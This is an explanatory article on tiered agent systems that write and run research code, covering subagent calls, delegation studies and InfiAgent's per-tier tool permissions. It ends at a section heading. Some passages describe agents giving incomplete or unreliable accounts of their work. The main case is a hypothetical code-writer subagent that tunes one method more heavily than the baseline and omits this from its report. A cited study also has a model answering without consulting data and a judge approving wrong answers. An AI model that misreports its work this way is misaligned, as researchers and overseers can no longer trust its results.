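# Agents Called as Tools: How Tiered Agent Systems Write, Run and Check Research Code

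## How one agent calls another as a tool

AI systems that carry out research from proposing an idea through running the experiment to drafting the paper began to appear alongside single-purpose tools in 2024, according to the survey *AI for Auto-Research* (2026). Some of these systems divide the work among AI agents arranged in tiers. A higher-tier agent plans the work and assigns tasks, and a lower-tier agent writes or runs the code and sends back a result. This arrangement is called agent-as-a-tool when the higher agent calls the lower one through the same interface it would use to read a file or run a script, and stays in charge afterwards.

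An agent that hands a task to another is the calling agent, and the one that receives the task is a subagent. The orchestrator is the agent at the top, which no other agent calls. InfiAgent (2025), the fullest published example, has several tiers of these calls, but two are enough to explain how they work.

### The agent loop

An agent is a language model run in a loop. The model chooses an action, receives the result and chooses again until it stops. Each action is a call to a tool, which is a function that the model can call by name with arguments, for example to read a file or run tests. The model only produces text, so ordinary software around it, called the harness, runs the function and returns the output to the model.

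Valente (2026), in *Understanding the Architecture of Coding Agents*, built a minimal coding agent called Ark to document how such programs work. Its central loop is only 18 lines long. On each pass, the harness asks the model for its next tool request. If the request is "finish", the loop returns the final answer and ends. Otherwise, the harness runs the tool, adds the output to a record and repeats the loop, up to a fixed number of passes. Ark has five tools: list a directory, read a file, search for text, run the tests, and finish.

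Language models keep nothing between requests, so the harness has to assemble the whole input each time: the system prompt (standing instructions that set out the agent's role and its tools), the task, and some account of what has happened so far. All of it must fit in the context window, the limited amount of text a model can take into account at once. Ark saves space by sending only its four most recent steps, with a short summary of the files it has read and the searches it has made.

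An agent's context window fills mostly with what the agent reads. Anthropic's *Explore the context window* simulates a session of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, with a window of 200,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process). The user's request to fix a bug takes 45 tokens. The four source files that the agent then reads take 6,900, and they stay in the window while the agent edits and tests. A research task that involves dozens of files and long training logs fills the window much faster, which is one of the main reasons for giving part of the work to another agent.

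### One call, step by step

Suppose a researcher wants to test a new training method that shows a small image classifier easy examples first against a baseline that shows all the examples in random order. The request goes to a planner agent, which can call two subagents, a code writer and a judge agent. The judge agent only decides whether another agent's work meets its brief. The planner is the orchestrator and sits in tier two, and its subagents sit in tier one.

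Before any call, the code writer is an entry in the planner's list of tools. Microsoft's Agent Framework documentation explains that the framework converts the inner agent into a tool with a name, a description and an input parameter, so the planner calls it the same way it would call a weather lookup. Anthropic's *Create custom subagents* lists the name and description as the only required fields. The calling model uses the description to decide when to delegate. Microsoft warns that a vague description may lead the model to call the wrong agent or skip the right one. "Writes and runs training experiments; needs the dataset path, the methods to compare and the number of runs" is a better description than "helps with code".

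The planner then writes the brief, which is the text and files it passes down with the task. In the Agent SDK, Anthropic's kit for building agents, the calling agent passes an ordinary subagent only a single string of text, so that string has to include any file path, error message or earlier decision the subagent needs. In Microsoft's worked example, an outer agent asks a travel-booking agent to book a flight to Paris and gets back a flight number and a price of $450. It then copies both into its request to an expense-filing agent, which has no other way of getting them.

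The subagent now runs its own loop, with its own instructions, tools and context window. The code writer might read thirty files, hit two out-of-memory errors, repair the script and train ten classifiers. None of this enters the planner's context. When the code writer stops, its final message, the report, goes back to the planner as the result of the tool call.

In Anthropic's simulated session, a subagent receives a 120-token task, reads 6,100 tokens of files and returns 420 tokens. The calling agent holds less text because it doesn't have to read the files itself. But the system as a whole processes more, because the subagent must first load its own system prompt, project instructions and tool descriptions, which take another 3,670 tokens.

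The calling agent also can't see how the subagent did the work. Microsoft lists this limited visibility as a drawback of the pattern, because the subagent's reasoning, retries and tool calls appear only in a trace, which a developer has to set up separately. The planner has to rely on the code writer's own account of its work and can't see anything that account leaves out.

Frameworks share this core but differ in details that can surprise a builder. In Strands Agents, another development kit, an agent passed as a tool takes a string and returns text, and an optional setting lets it remember earlier calls. The kit's sample code for a custom wrapper catches any crash and returns the error message as text, just as it would a real answer, so the calling model has to detect the failure from the text. Anthropic's SDK never delivers a service error as a subagent's result, and it marks the output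 as partial if the subagent runs out of turns. It also runs subagents in the background by default, so the report may arrive several steps after the call. A subagent can also start as a "fork", with a copy of the whole conversation instead of an empty context.

### Handoffs, pipelines and conversations

Agents can divide work in other ways, and the names are easy to confuse.

| Arrangement | What chooses the next step | What the receiving agent starts with | Where its result goes |
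|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-as-a-tool | The calling agent | The brief | Back to the calling agent |
| Handoff | The agent that holds control | The conversation so far | To the user, or to another agent |
| Fixed pipeline | Code that a developer wrote | Whatever the code passes in | To the next step in the code |
| Peer conversation | The agents, usually with a coordinator | Shared messages or tasks | To the other agents |

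In a handoff, the receiving agent keeps control unless it decides to hand it back. Microsoft stresses that this agent takes full ownership of the task, and OpenAI's *Orchestration and handoffs* bases the choice between a handoff and a tool call on which agent owns the final answer to the user. Handoffs suit customer support, where a refund specialist should take over the conversation, but they suit the training experiment badly. If the planner handed the task over, the agent that wrote the code would also tell the researcher whether the method works.

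In a fixed pipeline, ordinary code sets the order of the steps and agents do the work inside them. Microsoft recommends this for processes with set rules, such as when a document must always go through drafting, review, revision and approval in that order. This is useful for research code because a pipeline with a judging step calls the judge agent on every run that gets that far, while a planner that is free to choose its tools may never call it. Pipelines are less able to handle unexpected problems. If the baseline classifier fails to learn at all, a planner can stop and investigate, but a pipeline can do so only if its developer foresaw the case.

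Microsoft notes that most production systems combine the two approaches, and its framework can wrap an entire pipeline so that an agent calls it as a tool. Anthropic offers a version in which the model writes a script for the task, and the script runs the loop and branching and stores the intermediate results.

Even when agents talk to one another, a coordinator often directs them. In Microsoft's group chat, all agents see the full history, but an orchestrator picks the next speaker. Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions* describes agents that message one another directly and claim tasks from a shared list, but a lead agent still sets up the team and combines the findings. The feature is experimental and uses far more tokens than a single session. Anthropic recommends it for work such as investigating competing explanations of a bug, and a single session or subagents for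 sequential tasks and work with many dependencies. The training experiment is sequential, because nobody can judge the comparison until both sets of runs exist.

### A two-agent experiment from 2025

Documentation explains how the call works but doesn't show that splitting the work improves results. *Agent-as-Tool* (Zhang, 2025), an early test, used only two agents, a Planner that reasoned about a question and a Toolcaller that searched the web. The Planner, a small open model (Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct), wrote a sub-question in plain language. The Toolcaller, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, searched as often as it needed to and returned a summary, so the Planner never had to reason over raw search pages. Zhang trained only the Planner, using reinforcement learning on 180 questions, and masked the Toolcaller's text during training so that the reward would apply only to text the Planner wrote.

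The main result came on Bamboogle, a set of 125 questions that each require combining facts from separate places. The pair gave exactly the right answer to 63.2% of them, compared with 58.4% for Search-R1, a single model trained to search and reason by itself, which is a difference of six questions. On the other three sets, Search-R1 scored 2.4 to 10 points higher on exact answers. When any response containing the right answer was counted as correct, the pair scored higher on three of the four sets.

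On the looser measure, GPT-4o-mini working alone with web search beat the pair on one set (59.4% against 57.4%) and came within a point of it on two others. The pair led clearly only on Bamboogle. On exact answers, the pair led on every set, perhaps partly because training rewarded answers in the expected form. The Toolcaller's model could evidently find by itself much of what the two agents found together. The study shows that a small planner can direct another agent, but web search was the only tool tested, which leaves open whether dividing the work helps with code.

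### What sets research code apart

Most tool calls finish in seconds, but a call to a code writer may occupy expensive graphics processors (GPUs) for hours and then stop halfway. *TasteVal* (2026), a test of how well AI systems choose experiments, pairs a Researcher agent with a Coder agent, much as the example pairs a planner with a code writer. In preliminary runs, the Coder sometimes stopped because the model provider's service failed or because it gave up, so the developers had to add safeguards that restart it. Before an experiment uses any GPU time, a monitor between the two agents rejects experiment descriptions so vague that the Coder would have to make research decisions itself.

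Success is also harder to define for an experiment than for ordinary software, which usually comes with tests that catch many faults. Ark failed two of the ten tasks that Valente set it, although its code passed all the tests it could see in both cases. Hidden tests showed that one change raised the wrong type of error and the other renamed a function without updating every file that used it. Nobody can write a hidden test that settles whether an experiment's result is correct, because nobody yet knows the right answer.

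Programmers of scientific software met this difficulty long before language models and call it the oracle problem. *Testing Scientific Software* (2018), a literature review, reports one partial remedy, metamorphic testing, which checks whether the outputs of related runs compare as they should. For instance, reordering the test images should not change a trained classifier's accuracy. A failed check means the script has a fault, but a script can pass and still run the wrong experiment. *Best Practices For Empirical Meta-Algorithmic Research* (2025) warns that AI tools can produce "clean-looking, executable, yet wrong code".

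The researcher ultimately wants a claim, and the code is part of the evidence for it. In *Autonomous Research Agents*, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) examined 24 research systems and found that 83% released their code, but only 38% released the random seeds or execution records needed to reproduce a run. They also name ways such a claim can fail, including a weak baseline and a result picked afterwards from many attempts.

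Both could happen in the training experiment without an error message. Suppose the code writer reports 91.2% accuracy for easy-first training and 90.1% for random order, each averaged over five runs, and the numbers match the logs. But the code writer tried six learning rates (the setting for how far each training step moves the model) for easy-first training and only the default for random order. The report leaves this out because the brief didn't require it. The planner sees only the two accuracies and concludes that easy-first training works. An evaluator, a fixed program that scores both sets of classifiers and that the agents cannot change, would confirm the accuracies. A judge agent that receives only the report would have no grounds to object. If it can also open the workspace, the shared folder where the agents keep their code, data and notes, it might find six configuration files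 for one method and one for the other.

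## Deciding whether to delegate at all

If one agent had run the whole training experiment, it would have had the six learning rates in its context when it wrote its conclusion, though it might still have left them out. Every call to a subagent separates the agent that did the work from the agent that draws the conclusion, and it uses more tokens, so a builder needs a reason to add a second agent.

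Many coding agents work without subagents. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026) examined the source code of eleven coding agents. Aider has no subagents by design, and Mini-SWE-Agent has none either. Mini-SWE-Agent has only about 100 lines of code and a single tool, yet its reported results on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, are in the same range as those of systems a thousand times its size. The developers reported these results themselves, using different models at different times, so the results can't show what subagents would add to a given model. Measuring that requires running the same model on the same tasks with and without subagents.

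### One agent against several on whole programs

Lyu, Yin and Zhang (2026) made this comparison in *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?*, using Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, on tasks that each ask for an entire program or library. They drew 30 tasks at random from each of two benchmarks, ten at each of three levels of difficulty. In NL2Repo, the agent gets a written specification of a Python library. In ProgramBench, it gets documentation, example inputs and an executable of the program it has to rebuild. It can run this executable, called the reference program, on any input and compare the output with that of its own version. The researchers scored each result by the share of the benchmark's tests that it passed. These tests are hidden from the agent, so it has to decide for itself when it has finished.

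In one setup, a single agent worked alone. The other added one sentence to the prompt, which allowed the agent to delegate and let it decide how many subagents to start and how to divide the work. That agent delegated in every run, usually to between seven and ten subagents, which all worked in the same workspace. All agents used GPT-5.6 Sol, except the subagents in one variant, which used the cheaper GPT-5.6 Luna.

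| Benchmark | Setup | Final score | Mean cost | Mean time | Score after spending $3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NL2Repo | One agent | 67.7% | $3.02 | 26.6 min | 67.1% |
| NL2Repo | With subagents | 70.6% | $11.56 | 19.3 min | 31.5% |
| NL2Repo | With cheaper subagents | 65.3% | $5.12 | 33.7 min | 60.1% |
| ProgramBench | One agent | 76.2% | $5.69 | 39.3 min | 67.6% |
| ProgramBench | With subagents | 77.4% | $18.32 | 40.2 min | 0.0% |
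| ProgramBench | With cheaper subagents | 74.0% | $6.08 | 28.3 min | 50.3% |

Subagents added 2.9 points on NL2Repo at 3.8 times the cost of a single agent, and 1.2 points on ProgramBench at 3.2 times the cost. At equal cost, the single agent matched or beat the subagents on both benchmarks. Systems with cheaper subagents still cost more than the single agent and scored lower.

The gains are also small compared with the noise. Two runs of the same setup on the same ProgramBench task differed by about 7 points on average, and on 10 of the 30 tasks the gain from subagents changed sign when the comparison was repeated. If that noise is roughly normal, an average over 30 tasks has a standard error of about 1.6 points, which is more than the gain on ProgramBench. But the gain was also positive in two later generations of the model, so a small real effect seems likely. It was 1.5 points with GPT-6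 Sol, at 3.1 times the cost, and 4.7 points with GPT-6.1 Sol, at 2.6 times the cost. More than half of the 4.7 points came from a single task, on which the lone agent scored 13% and the group scored 88%.

Subagents saved time on NL2Repo. After five minutes, runs with subagents had passed 47% of the tests, against 17% for the single agent. NL2Repo tests each module separately, so modules that subagents write in parallel can pass early. ProgramBench tests the whole program, so no test passes until an agent has written the file that connects the modules. The orchestrator wrote that file after a median of 11.6 minutes, against 9.0 for the single agent, and the early lead seen on NL2Repo disappeared.

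A smaller replication with Claude Opus 5.5 on ten tasks from each benchmark had similar results. Subagents raised the ProgramBench score from 90.7% to 95.5% at 3.1 times the cost. They lowered the NL2Repo score from 94.4% to 90.5%, entirely because of one task in which the agents left out helper code that the tests import.

### Where the gain on hard tasks comes from

On ProgramBench, subagents helped more on hard tasks than on others, so Lyu and colleagues ran 16 of the hardest tasks to find out why. They found evidence for three mechanisms, and a single agent can at least partly reproduce each one.

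A single agent's checks of its own work can miss many failures. The researchers read all 17 single-agent runs of GPT-5.6 Sol on seven of the hard tasks. In every run, the agent stopped right after one of its own checks passed, even though many hidden tests still failed. The checks were narrow. For a database tool, for example, the agent's tests never connected to a database.

The researchers then told the single agent to try every command, option and input format of the reference program before writing any code, to record the outputs, and to check each recorded behavior before finishing. They call this short instruction the probe sentence. On a task called atlas, the single agent stopped at 47% without the probe sentence and reached 75% with it. The version with subagents had reached 77%.

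| Model | One agent | Gain from subagents, mean (median) | Gain from probe sentence, mean (median) | Extra cost of subagents | Extra cost of probe sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 56.4% | +8.8 (+4.9) | +6.7 (+1.3) | +275% | +50% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 55.5% | +6.0 (+6.7) | +0.8 (+2.5) | +291% | +5% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 73.5% | +2.8 (+3.1) | −1.5 (−0.8) | +176% | −9% |

With GPT-5.6 Sol, the probe sentence recovered about three quarters of the mean gain at a fraction of the price. It recovered less of the median gain (1.3 of 4.9 points), which suggests that it helped a few runs that had gone badly wrong but did little for the typical task. It did almost nothing for the two newer models. GPT-6.1 Sol already worked for 67 minutes before stopping, about twice as long as GPT-5.6 Sol, so it may have had little to gain from a reminder.

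The mean gain from subagents fell from 8.8 to 6.0 to 2.8 points over the three generations, and Lyu and colleagues conclude that newer single agents increasingly do this checking unprompted. The trend is less certain than those means suggest, because the median gain rose before it fell, and on the ten hard tasks in the original random draw it rose throughout, from 2.0 to 5.6 to 8.4 points. The amount of checking also doesn't track the gain closely. With GPT-5.6 Sol, the group ran 17 side-by-side comparisons with the reference program on the median task and the single agent ran about 15, yet the group scored 8.8 points higher. What the checks covered probably mattered more than their number.

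Delegation can also help because a new subagent starts with fresh context. A long-running agent carries its whole history and can keep making small edits to the same code with little improvement. To separate the effect of fresh context from that of delegation, the researchers took three hard tasks and let a single agent work for 8 to 12 hours, until its progress had slowed. They then either resumed the session or let the agent continue from the same code with its conversation cleared every three hours.

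The cleared sessions made faster progress over the first hour in all six comparisons, but in five the final scores were close. The exception was GPT-6.1 Sol on delta, a tool for viewing differences between files. The resumed session spent its first hour on the one open item in its notes, and six hours later it still passed exactly the same tests. The cleared sessions reread the notes and the manual, tried many options, and gained 10 to 20 tests within half an hour. Starting a new group of subagents from the same code raised the score sooner, but not higher for the same money.

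Modular code is the third mechanism, and the evidence for it is observational. On delta, a single GPT-5.6 Sol agent wrote all 7,728 lines in one file, while the group wrote 22 files. Delta was the only one of the three tasks where the group finished clearly ahead at equal cost with both models tested. Part of this lead could be due to the prompt, which told the group to split the work by module. When the researchers gave a single agent the same instruction, the instruction accounted for at most a quarter of the group's lead after four hours. But each setup had only one long run, and long runs with subagents cost about $500 on average.

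Subagents can also make the result worse. On solar, a compiler for the Solidity programming language, the GPT-5.6 Sol group finished 20 points below the single agent. It had spent less by then ($73 against $128), but it was also behind at equal cost. The single agent passed 434 tests that the group failed. The group had never passed 296 of these, and it had passed the other 138 but lost them while the orchestrator was editing the code. One edit added an error check that rejected any text string followed by a line break, which is how every import line ends. The orchestrator then ran 27 checks, but they all used one-line programs and didn't reveal the fault. Two other runs with subagents finished below the single agent. With Opus 5.5, however, the group scored 91.5% on solar and the single agent scored 81.3%, so delegation can help on this task.

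An extra run on an interpreter for the Lua language shows a different kind of loss. The orchestrator wrote the core and gave each of the nine standard libraries to a subagent. The single agent passed 76 tests that this group failed. Of those, 69 needed two of the libraries to call back into the core's record of active functions, a connection that no agent had been assigned to provide.

### Tasks that come apart and tasks that don't

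The Lua libraries looked like separate jobs but weren't. *When to Use Subagents* (Yuan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives a precise way to describe the difference. It treats each step of an agent's run as a point in a graph. A later step depends on an earlier one if deleting the earlier step from the agent's history would make the later action worse by more than a set threshold. A bridge edge is a link whose removal would split the graph in two. If only one link joins two stretches of work, a subagent can take one of them and needs to receive or return only one thing. If many links join them, splitting the work leaves one side without information it needs.

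Under the same model, delegation can save tokens. An agent rereads its history at every step, so if each step adds one unit of text, a run of T steps processes T(T − 1)/2 units. A run of 100 steps processes 4,950. Two subagents with 50 steps each process 1,225 apiece, plus 50 more if the second carries a single result from the first through all its steps, for a total of 2,500. Yuan and colleagues prove that a cut along a bridge edge never increases the amount of text processed. But they assume that the whole run is known in advance, and they ignore context compression and the instructions that each new subagent has to load.

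To test the idea, they compared one Codex agent with three existing multi-agent methods and with SAIGE, their own method, which starts a subagent only where it predicts a bridge edge. These are the scores with DeepSeek-V4-Pro:

| Benchmark | One agent | Three existing methods | SAIGE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal Bench 2.1 (command-line tasks) | 76.7 | 67.5 to 71.5 | 75.5 |
| NL2Repo (Python libraries) | 48.7 | 41.0 to 47.4 | 49.2 |
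| Deep Research Bench II (research reports) | 51.5 | 48.4 to 54.4 | 55.2 |
| AgentIF-OneDay (everyday assistant tasks) | 53.6 | 52.7 to 65.9 | 71.8 |

On the two coding benchmarks, every existing method did worse than a single agent, and SAIGE at best matched it. On research reports and everyday tasks, splitting the work usually helped. A second model, GPT-5.6 Luna, produced the same pattern. The researchers found fewer bridge edges in the coding tasks, but because this analysis came after the results, it supports the explanation without really testing it.

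Bridge edges are hard to recognize in advance. On the everyday tasks, SAIGE's predictions scored 0.66, where 1 means finding every true boundary and no false ones. False boundaries appeared to do more harm than missed ones, because a subagent can end up waiting for information that never arrives. When in doubt, it's therefore safer not to split the task.

More subagents didn't help either. The everyday tasks contained 2.8 bridge edges on average, and SAIGE did best with a limit of four agents, scoring 71.8. Raising the limit to six lowered the score to 64.0 and nearly doubled the input tokens. Keeping the limit at four but letting subagents call their own subagents, up to three tiers of calls deep, lowered the score to 63.2.

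### Comparisons at equal budgets

A group of agents usually processes more text than a single agent, and processing more text tends to improve results in either case. Lyu and colleagues note that Anthropic found token use alone explained 80% of the variation in its multi-agent research system's performance. A fair test of whether dividing the work helps therefore has to give the group and the single agent the same token budget.

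Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, give a theoretical reason to expect a single agent to win such a test. Let Y be the correct answer, C everything in the single agent's context, and M the messages that agents in a group pass to one another. The agents write M from C, so M can't hold more information about the answer than C does:

I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M)

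Here *I* stands for mutual information, which measures how much one thing reveals about another. A single agent that has *C* could write the same messages itself and then answer from them, so its best possible error rate is no higher than the group's.

The proof assumes that the agent makes perfect use of its context, C. Language models don't, especially when the context is long or full of irrelevant text, and Tran and Kiela show that the guarantee no longer holds once the agent is in effect working from a degraded copy of C. The proof also takes C as given. A subagent that searches the web or trains a model brings back facts that weren't in any agent's context, and the inequality doesn't show whether one agent would have gathered the same facts for the same money.

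Their experiment followed the theory closely. The agents answered, without tools, questions that require combining several facts. Each setup had the same budget of thinking tokens, the text a model writes while reasoning toward an answer. Across four models and two sets of questions, the single agent averaged 39.0% correct with a budget of 500 tokens. A debate between two agents averaged 38.0%, a planner with a chain of workers 37.6%, and workers on parallel subtasks 34.2%. The single agent was the best system or statistically tied with the best at every budget except the smallest, 100 tokens, which was too few for any useful reasoning.

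In *SwarmBench*, Gao, Jin and colleagues (2026) found the opposite on different work. They used Claude Haiku 4.5 as the orchestrator of a group of agents and as a lone agent, and let the lone agent keep reflecting and revising until it had used the same budget as the group. On writing long survey articles, the extra budget raised the lone agent's score from 26.2 to 31.3, but the group scored 40.5. The group also did better on questions about large sets of documents and on wide web searches, but not on finding the root cause of software failures, where it scored only 2.0.

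The type of task helps explain the contrast with Tran and Kiela. A single context degrades on a question over two dozen long documents, and the documents are easy to divide among subagents. The SwarmBench orchestrator could also choose among six models for its subagents, while the lone agent was always Haiku. Some of the gain may therefore come from picking a better model for each job, which doesn't require several agents at once.

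### What the single agent does wrong

*Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (Bechard, Marquez Ayala et al., 2026) compares a single agent with a pair of agents that used the same model and tools. In the pair, a planner explored the system and wrote a plan, and an executor carried it out. This closely resembles the pairing of planner and code writer in a research system, but the 729 tasks were office work, such as creating linked business records. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the pair succeeded on 74.8% of tasks at $0.80 per task, and the single agent on 72.7% at $0.56. With the stronger Claude Opus 4.6, the pair succeeded on 78.8% at $1.41, and the single agent on 78.7% at $1.22.

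The standard error of each success rate is about 1.5 points, so even the Sonnet gain could be due to chance. Sonnet's gain was largest, at 6.8 points, on ERPNext, a platform where many tasks require several dependent steps. There the planner looked up how the database defined its fields before the executor wrote to them. This could reveal that the label shown to users contradicted the field's name in the code, which a single agent that alternates between exploring and acting is more likely to miss. Bechard and colleagues think Opus 4.6 already does such planning internally.

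A larger study of data analysis puts most of the weight on what the single agent does when left alone. In *Same Context, Different Agents* (2026), Sourati, Liu and colleagues gave seven models 1,514 questions to answer from files, databases, documents and the web. The single agent could write Python and SQL. In the multi-agent version, a planner without tools delegated to specialist subagents, and a judge agent accepted each result or sent it back. Of all these comparisons, this one is the nearest to research code. The models fell into three groups according to how they behaved alone:

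| Habit of the single agent | Models | Change in accuracy with subagents | Cost multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers without looking at the data | GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 | +22.8 points | 4.0 |
| Looks, but gives up early | Gemini 2.5 Flash, GLM-4.7-Flash | +1.8 points | 2.3 |
| Investigates carefully | Claude Sonnet 5.5, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra | −5.0 points | 1.69 |

The benefit of subagents depended more on the model's habit of answering without tools than on its overall strength. Alone, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash had similar accuracy (21% and 25%), but subagents added 35 points for GPT-5.5 and less than one for Gemini. GPT-5.5 answered 54% of the questions without using any tool, although its instructions told it to compute answers from the data. The planner corrected this by demanding evidence. Forcing a single GPT-5.5 agent to act before answering, or to make as many model calls as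 the whole group, closed at most 37% of the gap. The agent typically ran one action and then repeated the answer it had already given.

The tiered structure made careful models less accurate. The judge agent approved 87% of their wrong answers, and they expressed doubt less often than when they worked alone. The judge could also be too strict. GPT-6 Astra by itself correctly answered a question about fraud reports in four calls. With subagents, the judge rejected the relevant table because its label read "Fraud and Other", and after 41 calls the system reported that nobody could determine the answer. The share of expected steps that the group completed rose by 11 points while its accuracy fell by 5, so the logs of such a system can look more thorough even when its answers are less accurate.

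These habits explain much of the disagreement among the studies. GPT-5.5 skipped the data, GPT-5.6 Sol stopped at the first passing check, and Haiku had more documents than it could use well. In each case the subagents supplied something the single agent lacked. When the single agent lacked nothing important, subagents mostly added cost, and on tightly linked work they introduced faults. Task difficulty alone is a weaker guide to whether to delegate. Lyu and colleagues point to another team that ran its own group of agents on all 200 ProgramBench tasks and found the largest gains on the easy ones.

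### A rule for research code

Most of these tasks are software construction, office automation or search. Research code resembles the software tasks in that its parts are tightly linked. In the training experiment, the data split, the training script and the accuracy calculation have to agree. If one subagent tuned easy-first training and another tuned the random-order baseline, the comparison would be unfair even if both worked carefully, because neither would know how many learning rates the other had tried. Splitting this work is safe only if the brief sets the learning-rate search for both methods in advance.

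Other parts of a research project can be separated from the rest. Reading twenty papers to find a suitable baseline, getting an unfamiliar code repository to run, and searching a long training log for the cause of a crash all involve a lot of reading and end in a short answer. Training ten classifiers at the same time is also separable, but it doesn't need extra agents because a script can start all ten runs.

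The simplest remedy from the software studies, the probe sentence, may not work for new experiments because it relied on a reference program, and a new experiment has none. On four hard NL2Repo tasks, which also lack one, Lyu and colleagues told the single agent to check every example in the specification instead, and its final score was lower on all four. Researchers sometimes have a partial substitute for a reference program, such as a published accuracy that the baseline should reproduce or the original authors' code.

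The cost multiples also need adjusting because they cover only model use. If a training run costs hundreds of dollars in GPU time, an extra $12 of tokens matters far less than a subagent launching the wrong run.

With these differences in mind, the evidence supports the following procedure:

1. Start with one agent and run it several times on a few typical tasks. Read the logs to see whether it stops early, answers without looking, or keeps reworking the same code.
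2. Try the cheap fix for that habit. If the agent stops early, name the checks it has to pass before finishing. If it's stuck, have it save notes to the workspace and start a new session with an empty context.
3. Delegate a piece of work only if the brief can state everything the subagent needs, the report can be short, and no other agent will edit the same files in the meantime. If any of this is doubtful, don't split.
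4. Keep the data split, the training script and the comparison between methods with one agent. If several agents do write code that has to fit together, make one of them responsible for each connection, and test the combined program on inputs that nobody has used yet.
5. Compare the result with a single agent that has the same total budget, including GPU time. Keep the subagents only if the gain is larger than the difference between repeated runs, or if finishing sooner is worth the extra cost.
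6. Repeat the comparison whenever the model changes.

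## Assigning tools, permissions and limits to each tier

An agent's tool list limits it more firmly than its instructions do, because a model can ignore a sentence in its prompt but can't call a function that the harness doesn't offer. *InfiAgent* (Yu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) includes both the prompts and the tool lists for agents in InfiHelper, a research assistant built on the paper's framework that takes a project from reading papers to writing one. The lists show how a tiered system can divide the rights to plan, write, run and judge, and where that division is incomplete.

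### InfiAgent's tiers

The appendix gives one example agent for each tier. The table numbers tiers from the bottom up, and a withheld tool is one that an agent lacks but another listed agent has.

| Agent | Tier | Tools held | Tools withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| idea_agent | 3 | Read and write files, list and create folders; call three agents that generate ideas, compare them and plan; call the judge | Run code, run shell commands, install packages, move files |
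| project_planner_agent | 2 | Read, write and move files, create folders; call the judge | Run code, run shell commands, install packages, list folders, call any other agent |
| code_builder_agent | 1 | Read, write and move files, create folders; run code, run shell commands, install packages; call the judge | List folders, call any other agent |
| judge_agent | Below all tiers | Read files, list folders, run code | Write or move files, create folders, run shell commands, install packages, call any agent |
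| Basic tools | 0 | File operations, code execution, web search and similar functions | Not agents, so they hold no tools |

All four agents also have a tool called final_output, which ends the loop and returns the report.

The planner can't execute code. It writes a design file for each script but can't check whether a package installs or a dataset loads, so the code builder has to handle those problems. This restriction keeps error messages and training output out of the planner's context. The arrangement follows the general structure of InfiAgent, in which most agents only plan and route work and the agents at the bottom carry it out.

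The judge can run code but has no tool for writing files, so it can rerun a script but can't repair it and then approve its own repair. This restriction is incomplete because a script that the judge runs can still write files. For example, rerunning a training script may overwrite the log that the judge was supposed to check. Giving the judge its own copy of the results would prevent this.

Most of the code builder's other restrictions have little effect because it can use its shell to list folders, delete files and install packages. The planner has no shell to make up for a missing tool. Its prompt requires it to go through every design file in a folder, but it can't list the folder, so it has to reopen the files by the names it remembers. A developer can catch such mismatches by checking every action in a prompt against the tool list.

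None of the listed agents can call the code builder or the project planner. These are only examples from a larger system, so some other agent presumably calls them, but the appendix doesn't show which agent gives the code builder its design files or which one receives its report.

The level numbering is also inconsistent. The paper's formulas number the levels from the top down, starting with the top agent at 0, while its appendix numbers them from the bottom up. *InfiAgent* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a second paper on the framework, puts the orchestrator at level 3 and the coder at level 2, above agents that search the web or handle files. "Level 1" can therefore mean the agents directly below the orchestrator, the code builder, or a web searcher, depending on the paper and section.

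### Five subagents per agent

An agent that can't do a task by itself splits it and passes the parts down:

T → {T₁, T₂, …, Tₖ}, with k ≤ K

Each part goes to an agent one tier lower, which either does the work or splits it again. Yu and colleagues typically set the cap on fan-out, *K*, to five so that no agent has too many others to coordinate, but they report no experiment comparing five with other values.

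If every agent can call *b* subagents and the calls go *L* tiers deep, the bottom tier has about *b*^*L* agents. With five subagents per agent and three tiers of calls, the orchestrator can reach 5 × 5 × 5 = 125 specialists, and no agent has to choose among more than five.

Short lists of subagents save context. In Claude Code, the description of every available subagent takes up context, and users see a warning when the descriptions of their own subagents exceed 15,000 tokens in total. If each description took 100 tokens, a flat list of 150 agents would reach that limit, while a planner with five subagents would read 500 tokens. Anthropic's *How and when to use subagents in Claude Code* also warns that having many subagents makes automatic delegation less reliable, and reports that most teams settle on a handful.

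The formula leaves out most of the overhead that depth adds. The 125 agents at the bottom need 31 planners above them (25 + 5 + 1). If all 155 subagents ran, and each first loaded 3,670 tokens as in Anthropic's simulated session, the system would process about 570,000 tokens before any work began.

Every extra tier also adds a brief that may omit something. If each brief has a 95% chance of including everything the subagent needs, the chance that three in a row all do is 0.95³, or about 86%. This is consistent with the experiments by Yuan and colleagues, whose system scored lower once subagents could call their own subagents.

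To ensure that no work gets lost, Yu and colleagues require the tasks at all levels together to make up the original task. But the original task is itself one of those tasks, so the condition holds even if a planner omits half the work. A useful version would require the bottom-level tasks alone to cover the original, along with the connections between them. The Lua interpreter described earlier would not have met that requirement.

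The cap limits the kinds of subagent an agent can call, not the number of calls. The idea_agent has four agents on its list, including the judge, but it is prompted to call the idea generator once for every reference file it finds, so 40 files would lead to 40 calls. A builder who wants to control spending needs a separate limit on calls, which belongs in the harness.

### Skipping tiers with a router

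In a strict hierarchy, a request to rerun one script would pass through every planner above the agent that runs it. InfiAgent puts a router in front of the hierarchy to send each user request straight to a suitable agent. In the 125-agent example, a request for a bottom-tier agent would skip the orchestrator and two planners. The paper doesn't give the router's rule for choosing an agent or measure how often it chooses correctly.

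If the router skips the planner, no new design files are written. The code builder's prompt assumes that it will receive the paths of two such files, one for its script and one for the whole project. Suppose a researcher asks to train the random-order baseline again with a new random seed. If the design files from the first run are still in the workspace, the router can safely send the request and the file paths straight to the code builder. A new method has no design files yet, so the request has to go through the planner.

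In Claude Code, the user can choose a subagent by typing @ and its name. This guarantees that the subagent runs, so the main agent can't pick the wrong one. The main agent still writes the brief, which gives the subagent its context.

### Separating writing, running and judging

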